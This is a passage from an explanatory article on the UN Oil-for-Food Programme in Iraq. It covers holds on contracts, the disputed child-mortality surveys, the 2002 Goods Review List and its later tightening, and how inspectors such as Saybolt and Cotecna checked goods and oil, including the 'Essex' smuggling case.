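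When UN experts went through the backlog in the summer of 2002, they found that very few of the goods were on the new list of items that needed special review. Gordon took this as evidence that most of the holds had been unnecessary. The list was long, and the United States had helped to write it. If most of the blocked goods were not on it, the American threshold for blocking a contract before 2002 had been much lower than the one Washington later accepted. Goods missing from the list could still carry some risk, though, because it was a diplomatic compromise.

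The critics' other main complaint was that Iraq could buy some goods but not others needed to use them. Gordon wrote that it could buy a sewage-treatment plant, for example, but not the generator needed to run it. According to a summary of her argument by the Future of Freedom Foundation, an American libertarian group, the unusable goods then piled up in warehouses and others accused Iraq of hoarding them. This is plausible, because a ministry might buy the pieces of a project under several contracts and the committee decided on each contract separately. The Secretary-General reported in March 2000 that drugs for chronic diseases were arriving erratically and without coordination.

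Missing parts were not the only reason for full warehouses. In 1999 the Secretary-General noted delays of three months in moving medicine, which can be shipped without waiting for other equipment, from Iraq's main receiving warehouse to hospitals and clinics. UN reports also criticised Iraq for ignoring advice on what to buy, but according to Katzman they did not accuse it of deliberately diverting Programme goods to the military or to supporters of the regime.

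### Food, water and health

The Programme greatly improved the food supply, but much of the infrastructure continued to decay. The fullest evidence comes from a study by eight researchers that the Independent Inquiry Committee published in 2005. They estimated that average food supplies had fallen below 2,000 kilocalories per person per day by 1994–95. After Programme food began to arrive in 1997, supplies rose to between 2,500 and 3,000, which was probably enough for most Iraqis, although the diet was poor in vitamins and minerals.

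The reduction in child malnutrition was one of the Programme's clearest successes, and it happened while the value of blocked contracts was rising. Most food contracts faced few holds. In central and southern Iraq, the share of children under five who were stunted, or too short for their age because of poor diet and illness, rose from about 18 percent in 1991 to more than 30 percent in 1996, then fell to about 22 percent by 1999. The researchers estimated that 360,000 fewer children were malnourished in 2000 than would have been without the Programme.

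Medical supplies did less good than they could have. The researchers thought the supplies had saved many lives but that many preventable deaths had still occurred, though they could not estimate either number. Equipment and medicines arrived sporadically, partly because of holds and the committee's procedures and partly because the Iraqi government did not cooperate.

Water was the worst problem. In September 2000 the Secretary-General reported that "the decay rate of the entire system is accelerating". UNICEF told the Council in 2001 that up to 40 percent of purified water was leaking away or becoming contaminated in the pipes, and that water and sanitation contracts worth half a billion dollars, a third of all those submitted, were blocked. The United States was blocking or delaying pipes, as well as the bulldozers and earth-moving equipment needed to lay them. In the Government of Iraq's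 *Letter dated 27 February 2001 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq* (2001), Iraq's interior minister also blamed holds for trouble supplying drinking water and disposing of waste.

Holds are therefore strongly connected to bad water, but they did not cause the original collapse. Gordon herself wrote that every sewage-treatment plant had broken down by 1996, before the first goods arrived under the Programme. More than half the employees in water and sanitation had left their jobs by then because inflation had made their pay almost worthless. Holds could prolong the damage by delaying repairs, and there is good evidence for this harm.

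The working group also faulted the Programme's design. It ran as a relief operation for more than six years, handing out imported goods when it could have done more to restore production and employment. Infrastructure repairs had a low priority even when no one raised a dual-use objection. The government distributed the rations in central and southern Iraq, which gave Saddam Hussein's regime more control over people who needed them to survive.

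### The dispute over child deaths

For years, the most influential evidence against the sanctions was a 1999 UNICEF survey of under-five mortality, the number of children per 1,000 live births who die before their fifth birthday. Between 1984–1989 and 1994–1999, the rate appeared to have risen from 56 to 131 in central and southern Iraq, while it fell from 80 to 72 in the Kurdish north. UNICEF's director said there would have been 500,000 fewer child deaths between 1991 and 1998 if mortality had kept falling as it had in the 1980s.

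The survey's interviewers visited 24,000 households in central and southern Iraq and 14,000 in the north, and took full birth histories from women who had ever been married. A panel of independent experts found no problems with the procedures or the data. But UNICEF directly supervised the work only in the north. In the rest of the country it worked with Saddam Hussein's government, which supplied the interviewers.

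Both opponents and supporters of the later war used the survey's results. Gordon cited 500,000 child deaths and attributed them to the sanctions. Tony Blair, the British prime minister at the time of the invasion, told an inquiry in 2010 that child mortality had fallen from 130 to 40 per 1,000 and credited this to Saddam's removal. *Diarrhoea and acute respiratory infections prevalence and risk factors among under-five children* recounts that Blacker, Jones and Ali had used the survey to estimate between 380,000 and 480,000 excess deaths from war and sanctions from 1991 to 1998.

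Doubts about the UNICEF survey began with Iraq's own 1997 census, which came to light after the invasion. The census's mortality data had serious errors, but the working group thought the data were inconsistent with a huge rise in deaths and suggested that the Iraqi government might have tampered with the UNICEF survey. The group estimated up to 68,000 additional deaths of children under five between 1991 and 1995, and found no reliable estimate for the years of the Programme.

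Dyson and Cetorelli (2017), in *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq*, compared the 1999 survey with three large household surveys from 2004, 2006 and 2011. All three put under-five mortality at around 40 per 1,000 in the late 1990s and showed a slight increase between 1990 and 1991, with no sign of a large, lasting one. Dyson and Cetorelli concluded that the Iraqi government had rigged the 1999 results to get the sanctions lifted. They could not establish how, but thought officials might have altered the data at entry or pressured the interviewers.

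The later surveys have weaknesses too, because people forget or leave out deaths from many years earlier. The organisers of the 2004 survey were so worried about this that they had every household interviewed again, but the new answers still gave surprisingly low rates. Only very large and similar errors in all three surveys could hide a doubling of child mortality. No document or confession proves the fraud, but manipulation is the most likely explanation for the gap. A 1995 survey in Baghdad also suggests manipulation. Researchers working with Iraqi government interviewers estimated 567,000 child deaths, but when teams with international supervisors went back to the families, they could not confirm many of the deaths.

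*The boundless attempts to conceal and justify the brutal Sanctions Regime*, by the campaign group GICJ, rejects Dyson and Cetorelli's finding. But the UN has accepted the lower figures in its population estimates, and raised its estimate of Iraqi life expectancy for 2000 to 2005 from 57 years to 70.

The famous estimate of deaths would have been poor evidence about the holds even if it had been right. It covered 1991 to 1998, and the first goods under the Programme arrived in March 1997, so most of those deaths would have come before there were any Programme contracts to block. The value of contracts on hold was about $1 billion in late 1999 and peaked more than two years later. The discovery that the estimate was false therefore removes a measure of what the war and the embargo did in the 1990s, but does not show that the holds did no harm.

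### Why the effect of holds is hard to isolate

American bombing in 1991 had damaged the power grid, which stopped water and sewage plants. Gordon quoted a Pentagon planner who said that the attacks on infrastructure were meant to "accelerate the effect of the sanctions". The embargo then deprived Iraq of the money and parts to make repairs. Iraq had been short of both for six years when members of the 661 Committee began to place holds on Programme contracts.

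Reported child mortality was lower in the Kurdish north, which was under the same embargo but outside Saddam's control. Many people took this as evidence that the regime was to blame for conditions elsewhere in Iraq. UNICEF said the Programme was too recent for differences in its management to explain the gap, according to MERIP's *UNICEF Establishes Blame in Iraq* (1999). Ali and Shah, who analysed the same data in *Sanctions and childhood mortality in Iraq* (2000), attributed the gap to better food and resources in the north. Much of the gap may never have existed, because the mortality figures for the rest of the country were unreliable.

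The timing of disease is also weak evidence of the holds' effect. Reported dysentery fell between 1996 and 1998 and rose again from 1999 to 2001, as holds were increasing. The working group thought the later rise was probably due to a severe drought, which left people with less water, and dirtier water. Holds on pumps and tankers would have made the drought harder to cope with, but the disease figures cannot show by how much.

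Gordon reported in 2002 that a fall in Iraq's oil income had also stalled more than $2 billion of fully approved humanitarian contracts. Even if the United States had lifted all its holds that year, some of the held goods would still have had to wait for funds.

Better data might have settled some of this. In a 1999 study, the public-health researcher Richard Garfield blamed the lack of reliable assessments on the failure to step up monitoring when the sanctions began in 1990. In June 2000 the Security Council asked for a comprehensive assessment of conditions in Iraq by independent experts, but Iraq refused to let them in.

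## What did the 2002 Goods Review List change?

The Goods Review List ended the 661 Committee's review of most civilian goods. Until May 2002, any member could put a hold on almost any contract outside the fast-track lists, for any reason and for as long as it liked. From 30 May 2002, the committee reviewed only items that UN weapons experts had found on a published list of dual-use goods. Everything else could go to Iraq once those experts had checked it. A suspect item no longer blocked the whole contract, and the committee had to decide within a deadline, though each member could still veto listed items.

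Since 1990 the embargo had banned all trade with Iraq apart from stated exceptions. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1409 (2002)* reversed this default by letting states permit the sale of any goods except military goods and listed items that the committee had not approved. The old rules had also treated a lack of objection as approval, so in practice the reform changed who could object, to what, and for how long.

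### From "smart sanctions" to a unanimous vote

The United States and Britain proposed the reform in the spring of 2001 under the name "smart sanctions". They wanted to free civilian trade while focusing controls on weapons-related goods and on the smuggling that gave Iraq money outside the escrow account. Jordan, Syria and Turkey traded with Iraq outside the Programme and stood to lose from tighter border controls. Iraq wanted the sanctions lifted rather than reformed, and stopped its oil exports under the Programme for about five weeks in protest. Russia threatened a veto. On 3 July the Council postponed the decision and extended the existing arrangements for 150 days.

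When the Council returned to the matter in November, it still had the list drafted that summer. The annex to the UN Security Council's *Draft resolution* (2001) is dated 29 June 2001. The list combined the 1051 list with nine categories of dual-use goods and fourteen individual entries, ranging from encryption equipment to low-bed trailers. The nine categories matched those of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among more than thirty states, including Russia and the United States. The draft resolution dropped the new border controls and only restated the existing duty of states to prevent unauthorised sales, so Iraq's neighbours no longer had much to oppose.

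The Council adopted the draft unanimously as Resolution 1382 on 29 November 2001. The public meeting lasted three minutes, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Extends Iraq 'Oil-for-Food' Programme for Six Months* (2001). The resolution committed the Council to bring the list into force on 30 May 2002, subject to any refinements members agreed before then.

Both the list and the procedure changed between the November draft and the May version. The November draft set no deadline for the committee, so a member could have kept a listed item waiting indefinitely, much as before. The May version gave the committee ten working days and extended the time for disputing an expert's finding from two working days to ten. It also weakened a safeguard by requiring UN officials to assess the humanitarian, economic and security effects of approving or refusing a listed item only if the supplier's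 mission asked. The November draft had required that assessment for every listed item.

On 14 May 2002 the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1409, sponsored by Russia, China, France, the United States, Britain, Bulgaria and Norway. Gordon attributed Russia's change of mind to the release of Russian contracts that had been on hold. John Wolf, the US assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation, gave a different account in Washington File's *Wolf Discusses Revised Iraq Sanctions* (2002), an interview with the State Department's news service. Asked what the United States had done to secure agreement, he described intensive consultations, especially with Russia, and refinements to the entries on growth media, lasers, telecommunications and chemical sprayers. He did not mention held contracts, but an official would have had little reason to volunteer such a trade. Both accounts may be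 true, since Russia could have wanted both a better procedure and payment for its companies.

Syria, then an elected member of the Council, was the only country to explain its vote. Its ambassador, Mikhail Wehbe, said Syria had proposed ways to stop the political blocking of contracts and spare exporters extra costs, but that the proposals had been deadlocked. He also objected to denying Iraq the means of self-defence and called for an end to the sanctions. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Approves List of Revised Sanctions on Iraq* (2002), Syria voted in favour to preserve the Council's unity.

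### How the new procedure worked

A supplier of water pumps still applied to the Office of the Iraq Programme through its country's UN mission. The application had to include the signed contract, full technical specifications and a spreadsheet listing every spare part and accessory. The office registered the application and passed it to experts from UNMOVIC and the International Atomic Energy Agency, who compared each item with the Goods Review List.

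If the experts found nothing on the list, the office told Iraq and the mission, and the supplier could ship the pumps. If they found military goods, the application failed and the mission received a written explanation. If they found a listed item, such as a control unit, only that item went to the committee. The remaining goods counted as approved, and the mission could request an approval letter for them.

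Contracts could now go ahead in parts, so a single component, such as a control unit, no longer held up an entire power station. The station might still not work, since the supplier could ship the rest and then be refused the control unit. The supplier and the Iraqi buyer therefore had to agree before a contract was split. The mission could also ask UN officials to tell the committee whether the project would be viable without the component.

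Before the item reached the committee, the mission could dispute the experts' finding by supplying new technical information. The experts' second decision was final. The committee could then approve the item, approve it with conditions, refuse it or ask for more information.

| Step | Who acted | Time allowed | If nobody acted in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Office of the Iraq Programme | 10 working days | No rule |
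| Technical review | UNMOVIC and the International Atomic Energy Agency | 10 working days | Application approved |
| Request to reconsider a finding | Supplier's mission | 10 working days | Listed item went to the committee |
| Decision on a listed item | 661 Committee | 10 working days | Item approved |
| Decision after receiving more information | 661 Committee | 20 working days | Item approved |
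| Petition against a refusal | Supplier's mission | 30 working days | Refusal stood |
| Decision on the petition | 661 Committee | 5 working days | No rule |

Suppliers also faced deadlines. If the office, the experts or the committee asked for information, the mission had 90 days to provide it before the application became inactive. After another 90 days, the application lapsed. The supplier could resubmit a refused or lapsed item under a new or amended contract, with the old application attached.

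A single government could still stop a listed item, because the committee still decided by consensus. However, the committee now had to explain a refusal. Members could also still delay items, though only listed ones, by asking for more information, and no rule limited how often they could ask.

The new review had longer deadlines than the old one. Unlisted goods could take twenty working days, or four weeks, to pass registration and technical review, while the old deadlines had added up to less than two weeks. A listed item could take forty working days even if nobody disputed the finding or asked a question. The reform saved time mainly on contracts that would otherwise have gone on hold.

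The new procedure could also have slowed the approval of food and medicine, because it replaced the fast track. Weapons experts now had to review every application, including those for flour, unless they had identified a category of goods as harmless and the committee had agreed that the office could approve those goods alone.

The procedure gave nobody the task of judging whether a price was fair. Committee members could ask for copies of applications only after approval, and only for information. The fast track's weak price checks therefore extended to most other goods.

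### What was on the list

The American mission sent the final list to the Council on 3 May 2002. It ran to about 300 pages, according to the US government's summary *Security Council Revises Iraqi Sanctions List* (2002). The list, in Cunningham's *Letter dated 3 May 2002 from the Deputy Permanent Representative* (2002), devotes 160 pages, more than half the total, to goods useful for conventional forces. The nuclear section takes up 90 pages, the missile section 24, the chemical section 18 and the biological section nine. RFE/RL (2002), the US-funded broadcaster, nevertheless described it as a list of items for possible biological, chemical, nuclear or ballistic missile programmes.

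Most equipment entries defined goods by properties an expert could check against a technical specification. A water pump, for example, needed the committee's approval only if it met three conditions. It had to be one of several special types, such as a magnetic-drive or diaphragm pump, be able to move at least ten litres a minute, and have all the surfaces touching the liquid made of corrosion-resistant materials such as glass, titanium or high-nickel alloys. A chemical plant might need such a pump to handle a nerve agent's ingredients, but a waterworks could usually use one made of ordinary steel.

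The entries for sprayers distinguished between chemical and biological risks. Chemical sprayers were listed if they were made of corrosion-resistant materials, worked at a pressure of one bar or more and produced droplets of 300 microns (0.3 millimetres) or smaller. Biological agents have to be inhaled deeply to work, so the limit for aircraft sprayers was an average droplet size of 15 microns at a flow of more than one litre a minute. Farmers could still buy many kinds of sprayer without the committee's approval, but a corrosion-resistant lining could bring a sprayer under the list.

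Some thresholds were so low that they covered almost all useful versions of a product. Every optical fibre cable longer than five metres was listed, so nobody could build a modern telephone network without the committee's approval. However, mobile phone equipment that used common civilian standards such as GSM was exempt from the entry on radios that spread or hop their signals across frequencies, a technique that armies use to avoid jamming.

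In early 2001 the United States had blocked vaccines against hepatitis, tetanus and diphtheria, which was one of its least defensible objections. The Goods Review List did not include those diseases or toxins, so the committee would no longer have seen the contracts. But vaccines against cholera, typhoid and influenza did need the committee's approval, which left room for similar objections. Cholera and typhoid vaccines were plainly useful to civilians in a country with failing sewage plants.

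The computer entry needed a formula, because buyers could combine many weak processors into a powerful machine. Digital computers were listed if their "composite theoretical performance" exceeded 28,000 million theoretical operations per second (Mtops). To calculate this, an expert first multiplied each processor's speed by a factor for the length of the numbers it handled:

L = 1/3 + (word length in bits) / 96

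The factor was 1 for 64-bit numbers and 2/3 for 32-bit numbers. The expert then added the processors' ratings together. If the processors shared memory, the fastest counted in full and each of the others counted at 75 percent. Twenty 64-bit processors that shared memory and were rated at 2,000 Mtops each would score 2,000 + 0.75 × 19 × 2,000 = 30,500 Mtops, and the machine would need review.

But if the same twenty processors sat in separate computers on an office network, the rules counted each computer separately, at 2,000 Mtops, and each would pass. The list also covered equipment for linking computers at more than 1.25 gigabytes a second, which made it harder to build a fast cluster. Slower clusters could escape review and still do work that divided easily into separate parts.

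### What happened to the backlog

Resolution 1409 also divided the contracts already on hold, worth more than $5 billion, into two categories. Category A covered contracts in which UNMOVIC had identified goods from the 1051 list, as well as contracts processed before Resolution 1284 of December 1999 that any committee member had judged to contain such goods. The Office of the Iraq Programme returned these to the suppliers' missions, which could resubmit them as new applications. Category B covered the rest, which the office put through the new procedure itself. It had 60 days to start and another 60 to finish, which gave it a deadline of mid-September 2002.

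The value of contracts on hold could therefore fall without any more goods being approved. A category A contract left the backlog as soon as the office returned it, even though Iraq was no closer to receiving the goods. The supplier then had to decide whether to reapply, sometimes years after agreeing the original price.

Gordon reports that the experts who reviewed the backlog found very few listed goods. If that finding covers only category B, it is less surprising, because the office had already taken out the contracts known to contain 1051 goods, all of which were also on the new list. The finding would still be evidence against the holds in category B, but it would provide little evidence about the backlog as a whole.

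In December 2002, after seven months of experience with the procedure, the Council left all the deadlines unchanged, which suggests that members did not regard the speed of review as the main problem. The Council also repeated the instructions for clearing the backlog, including the two 60-day periods, which had already run out. Some contracts may still have been waiting, or the drafters may have copied the old paragraph.

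### Criticism and the tightening of December 2002

American officials hoped that the reform would shift the blame for hardship in Iraq. Wolf said there could now be "no excuse" for evading the controls, and that the changes would show that the regime was responsible for its people's condition. David Cortright, the president of the Fourth Freedom Forum, an American disarmament group, agreed that responsibility now lay increasingly with Baghdad. He told RFE/RL that there would be no restriction on civilian imports, but fibre-optic cable and cholera vaccine still needed the committee's consent.

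Cortright also expected the unanimous vote to pressure Iraq to readmit inspectors. They returned in November 2002, but by then the United States was threatening to invade, a more likely reason for Iraq's decision than a new list of goods.

Jonathan Tucker, a former UN inspector in Iraq, pointed to a problem the list did not solve. Iraq had used a vaccine plant and a biological pesticide plant to make weapons agents, and inspectors had grown suspicious because Iraq's production capacity far exceeded its domestic needs. But most thresholds in the May list applied to individual items. Powdered growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria, was listed only in containers of five kilograms or more, so Iraq could in principle have ordered tonnes of it in smaller packages without the committee's approval.

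The UN Security Council addressed this weakness in *Resolution 1454 (2002)*, which it adopted on 30 December by thirteen votes to none, with Russia and Syria abstaining. The resolution lowered several thresholds and added new goods to the Goods Review List.

| Goods | Reviewed from May 2002 | Reviewed from 31 December 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory shakers for biological material | Flask capacity above 250 litres | Flask capacity above 25 litres |
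| Batch centrifuges for biological material | Capacity of 25 litres or more | Capacity of 10 litres or more |
| Powdered growth media | Containers of 5 kg or more | Quantities above estimated civilian need |
| Microbiological yeast extract | Containers of 5 kg or more | Any quantity |
| Ciprofloxacin and three other antibiotics | Not listed | Quantities above estimated civilian need |
| Weather radar | Exempt | Any |

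The new rules on quantity differed from the old thresholds. The Secretary-General had 60 days to set "consumption rates" for certain medicines and chemicals, based on typical civilian use at different times of the year. The Secretariat would approve orders within those rates and send larger ones to the committee. The rates also applied to atropine in stronger doses, to the autoinjectors soldiers use to inject themselves with an antidote, and to organophosphate pesticides. Atropine has ordinary medical uses, but it also treats nerve-agent poisoning, so an army planning to use such agents might stockpile it for its own troops.

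The change made some purchases of growth media easier, even as it restricted others. A hospital could now order a five-kilogram container without the committee's approval if the quantity stayed within the limit. The extra controls on medicines were harder to reconcile with the reform's purpose. Ciprofloxacin protects against anthrax, but doctors also use it for common infections. An estimate of normal demand could easily be too low in a country recovering from years of shortages or facing an epidemic.

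The resolution also extended the controls on vehicles. The November 2001 draft had covered low-bed trailers at least three metres wide that could carry more than 30 tonnes. The December 2002 entry lowered these thresholds to two metres and 20 tonnes and set further conditions on height, axles and tyres. A truck now needed review if it had all-wheel drive, a reinforced chassis, an engine of at least 370 horsepower or any of several other features. The concern about military use was justified, because Iraqi ministries had bought trucks for the military, but many of these features are also useful on building sites and bad roads.

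UN officials also received new tasks. The weapons experts had to record orders that exceeded normal civilian requirements and items whose specifications left it unclear whether they were on the list. The committee could ask Iraq to explain an apparent stockpile and have the Office of the Iraq Programme investigate. The deadline for the consumption rates was 28 February 2003, less than three weeks before the invasion began on 20 March.

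## Who checked the goods at the border, and what could they see?

Private inspection companies checked the goods that Iraq bought through the Programme: the British firm Lloyd's Register until January 1999, and then the Swiss firm Cotecna. Their agents compared each shipment with its paperwork and confirmed that it had arrived, which allowed the UN to pay the supplier. The agents had no power over goods from outside the Programme, and their job ended at the border. UN relief observers were supposed to follow the goods from there, but Iraqi officials escorted and watched the observers. Iraq's civilian ministries passed $1.9 billion of goods on to bodies that had no right to them, mainly the defence ministry.

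### How authentication worked

Programme goods entered Iraq at Zakho on the Turkish border, Trebil on the Jordanian border, Al-Waleed on the Syrian border and the Gulf port of Umm Qasr. When a consignment of water pumps arrived, an agent checked the bill of lading and other shipping papers against the 661 Committee's approval letter, then checked both against the pumps. The agent could count or weigh the goods, look them over for quality, take samples and, "when necessary", send the samples to a laboratory. If everything was in order, the agent noted this on copies of the approval letter and the invoice and notified the UN, a step called authentication.

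The Independent Inquiry Committee's *Manipulation of the Oil-for-Food Programme by the Iraqi Regime* (2005) described these inspections as commercial. Their purpose was to confirm that Iraq had received what the UN had approved. Neither Resolution 986 nor the UN's agreement with Iraq provided for the agents to stop or even report smuggled goods. Several former inspectors said that smuggling was widespread or obvious, and that they were frustrated at having no authority to act on it.

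Alia, a Jordanian company in which Iraq's transport ministry secretly held a stake, agreed to supply Toyota vehicles under the Programme. At Iraq's request, it raised the price by more than $4,000 per vehicle and spent the extra money on fifty more vehicles, which it shipped to Iraq without inspection. An agent authenticating the approved vehicles against the approval letter would have found nothing wrong.

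Agents also seem to have missed problems with the goods they inspected. In July 1999 Benon Sevan told the Security Council that defective supplies were a major problem for Iraq. One witness told the Independent Inquiry Committee that companies routinely substituted cheaper goods, and that these cleared inspection even when the shipping papers plainly described something different from the contract. If so, the agents were failing at the simplest part of their job, but the witness was anonymous and the inquiry gave no figures.

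Iraqi officials complained that Cotecna triggered payment by stamping the papers before Iraq could test the quality of the goods. Felicity Johnston, the UN's chief customs expert, said her office feared that Iraq would use an inspection before payment as leverage to demand kickbacks. Early payment denied Iraq that leverage, but it also left the Iraqi buyer with little power over a supplier who had delivered poor goods.

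### How the UN chose Lloyd's and Cotecna

The UN awarded Lloyd's the contract to inspect goods on 23 August 1996, a week after it chose a Dutch company, Saybolt, to inspect oil exports. The Independent Inquiry Committee's *Interim Report* (2005) found that the UN had not followed its own procurement rules in either case and that political considerations had played a part. A steering committee of UN officials had intervened in both competitions.

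The UN put the goods inspection contract out for bidding again in 1998 and chose Cotecna that December. Kojo Annan, the Secretary-General's son, was affiliated with the company at the time. The Independent Inquiry Committee later documented his efforts to help Cotecna win the contract. It found no evidence that Kofi Annan had influenced the selection and insufficient evidence to conclude that he had known of Cotecna's bid.

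The Independent Inquiry Committee also traced two payments of $135,000 that a Cotecna affiliate made on 3 March 1999, soon after the UN contract began. One went to an account controlled by Michael Wilson, a Cotecna executive close to Kojo Annan, and the other to an account controlled by an official of the World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency. Two years later, 20,000 Swiss francs marked as being for "Mr. Annan" went from Wilson's account to a football business in which Kojo Annan had invested. Cotecna said the $135,000 payments were a fee for help winning a contract with Tanzania, which it had signed in January 1999. The inquiry could not conclude that they were connected with the UN contract, and recommended further investigation.

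### How well the inspectors worked

The Independent Inquiry Committee found no systematic breach of contract by Lloyd's or Cotecna, and no widespread fraud. But it reviewed only part of their work, because it concentrated on allegations of corruption. It also noted that neither the UN nor any member state had made a major complaint. The lack of complaints is weak reassurance, since most governments could not know what happened at an Iraqi border post.

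The inspectors were less positive. They described too few staff, faulty or missing equipment, a lack of technical expertise and too little independence from the Office of the Iraq Programme. Jean Azouri, who had worked for both companies, said that the office made the final decisions on authentication. Arthur Ventham, a former Cotecna inspector, told a US Senate subcommittee in 2005 that the company was badly managed and trained its inspectors poorly. He also said he knew of no case of anyone bribing a Cotecna inspector or offering to.

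Some agents also faced threats. They worked at posts far from the UN's compound in Baghdad and reported hearing people cock firearms behind them. In other incidents, armed men lined up in front of the agents' work area and aimed at it.

The UN's internal auditors examined each inspection contract once.

| Company | Audit report | Problems found |
|---|---|---|
| Lloyd's | July 1999 | Some bulk cargo, medicines and vaccines not independently checked; long waits for sample results; possible overcharging |
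| Saybolt | July 2002 | Overcharging or overpayment; the UN did not use its right to vet inspectors |
| Cotecna | April 2003 | Fewer staff than the contract required; extra costs added before work began; attendance records poorly checked |

The Independent Inquiry Committee's *Internal Audit Reports on the United Nations Oil-for-Food Programme* (2005) put the total losses from these problems at about $1.4 million. It blamed the contractors for misunderstanding or ignoring the terms of their contracts, and the Office of the Iraq Programme for failing to monitor them. The office's managers often disputed the recommendations, and the auditors apparently did not follow up on Saybolt or Cotecna. The Cotecna audit came nineteen days after the invasion began, too late to be of much use.

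The audits dealt mainly with staffing and invoices. They did not test whether the goods delivered matched the contracts in price and quality, so they provide little evidence on whether the inspections worked. In one case that the inquiry ran out of time to resolve, Cotecna authenticated two tugboats, together worth more than $7 million, that had supposedly reached Iraq a few days before the invasion. The company defended its decision.

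### Saybolt and the "Essex"

Saybolt measured the oil that left through Ceyhan in Turkey and the Mina al-Bakr terminal in the Gulf. Ceyhan had flow meters but Mina al-Bakr did not, so the UN depended entirely on Saybolt's inspectors there to measure the oil in a tanker's hold after loading. In 2001 Iraq exploited this weakness with a tanker called the "Essex".

Ibex, a French oil services company, was the buyer on paper. Trafigura, a large commodities trader, financed the purchases and resold the oil. According to the Independent Inquiry Committee, the scheme began with a contract that Iraq had cancelled in December 1999, which cost Trafigura more than $690,000. Early in 2001 Trafigura asked for a meeting in Baghdad. Iraqi officials first offered cheap oil as compensation, then proposed adding unapproved oil to an approved cargo. Iraq would keep 80 percent of the proceeds and Ibex the rest.

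| | First loading | Second loading |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 16 May 2001 | 27 August 2001 |
| Barrels approved | 1.8 million | 1.8 million |
| Barrels recorded on board | 2,027,622 | 2,059,076 |
| Trafigura's payment to an offshore Ibex company for the extra oil | €5.1 million | €6.4 million |
| Amount that reached Iraq's account in Beirut | €4.2 million | €5.2 million |

Iraq received a little over 80 percent of Trafigura's payment each time, which fits the split the officials had proposed.

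The scheme depended on Saybolt's team leader at the terminal, Armando Carlos Oliveira, keeping quiet. Iraq's former oil minister, Amer Rashid, said his staff had offered Oliveira cash and that Iraq had also promised him two percent of the proceeds. The inquiry found that Oliveira had received $105,819, most of it in September 2001. Oliveira denied taking bribes or knowing about the extra oil, but bank records and Rashid's letters from 2002 supported Rashid's account. A Trafigura representative who had supervised the loading also said Oliveira had written the figures on the forms recording the full cargo but had refused to sign them.

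The UN learned of the scheme from the tanker's captain, Theofanis Chiladakis, who wrote to one of its oil overseers in September 2001. He enclosed two bills of lading for each loading, one for the approved oil and one for the extra. The letter arrived on 9 October. The Office of the Iraq Programme then let Saybolt investigate itself. Saybolt relied largely on Oliveira's word and cleared him within eight days, and the office adopted the company's findings. A UN lawyer warned Sevan that the UN had to investigate the matter itself, including Saybolt's conduct. Sevan also gave Iraq a chance to answer the allegations before he told the 661 Committee, about two weeks after his office had heard of them.

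By then the "Essex" was at Curaçao with the second cargo, and the authorities there stopped it from unloading. The committee asked six governments to investigate. By October 2005 Britain and France had closed their investigations, the Dutch and American ones were still open, and nobody had faced charges.

Saybolt did not contest the inquiry's finding that Oliveira had taken a bribe. It said its own investigation had found no evidence that employees were involved, and that it had suspended him when new information emerged in February 2005, after which he resigned. Rashid said Saybolt's managers had not known. Trafigura said Ibex and Iraq had deceived it and that it had relied on a corrupt inspector. Trafigura's account is hard to reconcile with the documents. Its representative signed the forms showing the full cargo, and the bills of lading for the extra oil named a Bahamian company that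 Trafigura owned. Jean-Paul Cayre, the head of Ibex, admitted in a sworn statement that his company had paid Iraq for the extra oil, and said Trafigura was part of the scheme.

The inquiry found no other case of this kind, but there may have been others. The "Essex" case came to light because a captain kept copies of the papers and sent them in. Saybolt, which had earned more than $31 million from the Programme, refused to let the inquiry interview up to ten of its current employees, saying it had reached the financial limits of its cooperation.

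A second incident involved Peter Boks, then Saybolt's managing director. In December 1999 he recommended the Dutch oil company Petroplus, a Saybolt client, to Rashid as a buyer. Petroplus received two allocations of 1.5 million barrels and bought the oil. Boks at first told investigators that he knew nothing about the allocations, and admitted the recommendation only after they showed him an Iraqi list with his name on it. The inquiry found no sign that he had profited or that the inspections had suffered. It still called this a serious conflict of interest, because he had asked for a favour from the government whose exports his company was monitoring.

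### Following the goods inland

The UN's relief observers worked under much tighter restrictions than its weapons inspectors had. UNSCOM's inspectors needed no visas and could visit any site without notice. In the 1996 negotiations, Iraq refused similar terms for the Programme. The final agreement promised observers freedom of movement "in connection with the performance of their functions" and access to documents after discussion with the Iraqi authorities, but it also required them to coordinate with those authorities. The Independent Inquiry Committee reported that Iraq used this clause to insist on escorts from its ministries, which made it harder for observers to inspect thoroughly and report candidly.

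Iraqi surveillance went well beyond the escorts. Local employees who worked with the observers had to report to the authorities every week, and the humanitarian coordinators' drivers had to report every two or three weeks. Observers could not use cameras. Staff believed that Iraqi intelligence had bugged the UN's headquarters in the Canal Hotel in Baghdad, and one local engineer used hand signals to suggest going outside to talk. Farid Zarif, who served there as an observer and later as deputy coordinator, said it was common knowledge that Iraq "monitored the United Nations more than the United Nations monitored Iraq".

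Staff also had reason to fear for their safety. In June 2000 a gunman killed two employees of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. An Iraqi court acquitted the accused of murder and, according to a UN legal adviser, held the UN culpable for the suffering of Iraqis. The next month the UN suspended missions between Basra and Umm Qasr for two weeks after an Iraqi official warned of a plan to kidnap staff on that road.

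Iraq could also expel people whose work it disliked. In June 2001 it ordered out the UN's security adviser, Abraham Mathai. The humanitarian coordinator, Tun Myat, thought Mathai had become "too good at his job". In September Iraq gave five more officials seventy-two hours to leave and refused to disclose its evidence against them. Three of the five wrote reports or analysed data, so losing them made it harder for the UN to record what observers saw. Sevan protested that Iraq had no right to expel UN staff, but told the five to leave for their own safety.

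The UN had sometimes successfully resisted Iraqi demands to remove its staff. Staffan de Mistura, an early coordinator, said that Iraq often backed down when he challenged an expulsion that had no factual basis. In January 1999 the UN refused an Iraqi request to withdraw American and British relief staff, and the Security Council supported the refusal. Giving way in 2001 may have protected the officials concerned, but it also showed the remaining staff that they could be expelled too.

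Weak management in New York made matters worse. In 2003 the UN's internal auditors found that the division responsible for supporting field observation had been "increasingly marginalized", and that communication was poor and reporting lines were unclear. The auditors' chief, Dileep Nair, approved the report for publication in June but withdrew his approval within weeks. One auditor recalled that Nair later refused to publish even a summary, because at that moment it would "hurt the United Nations".

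### Goods that went to the military

Border agents let through the trucks that civilian ministries bought for the armed forces, because the trucks had been approved and arrived as described. The ministries then handed them over to the military. The Independent Inquiry Committee calculated from internal data that Iraq had diverted $1.9 billion of Programme purchases to bodies not entitled to them.

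| Recipient | Value of diverted goods |
|---|---|
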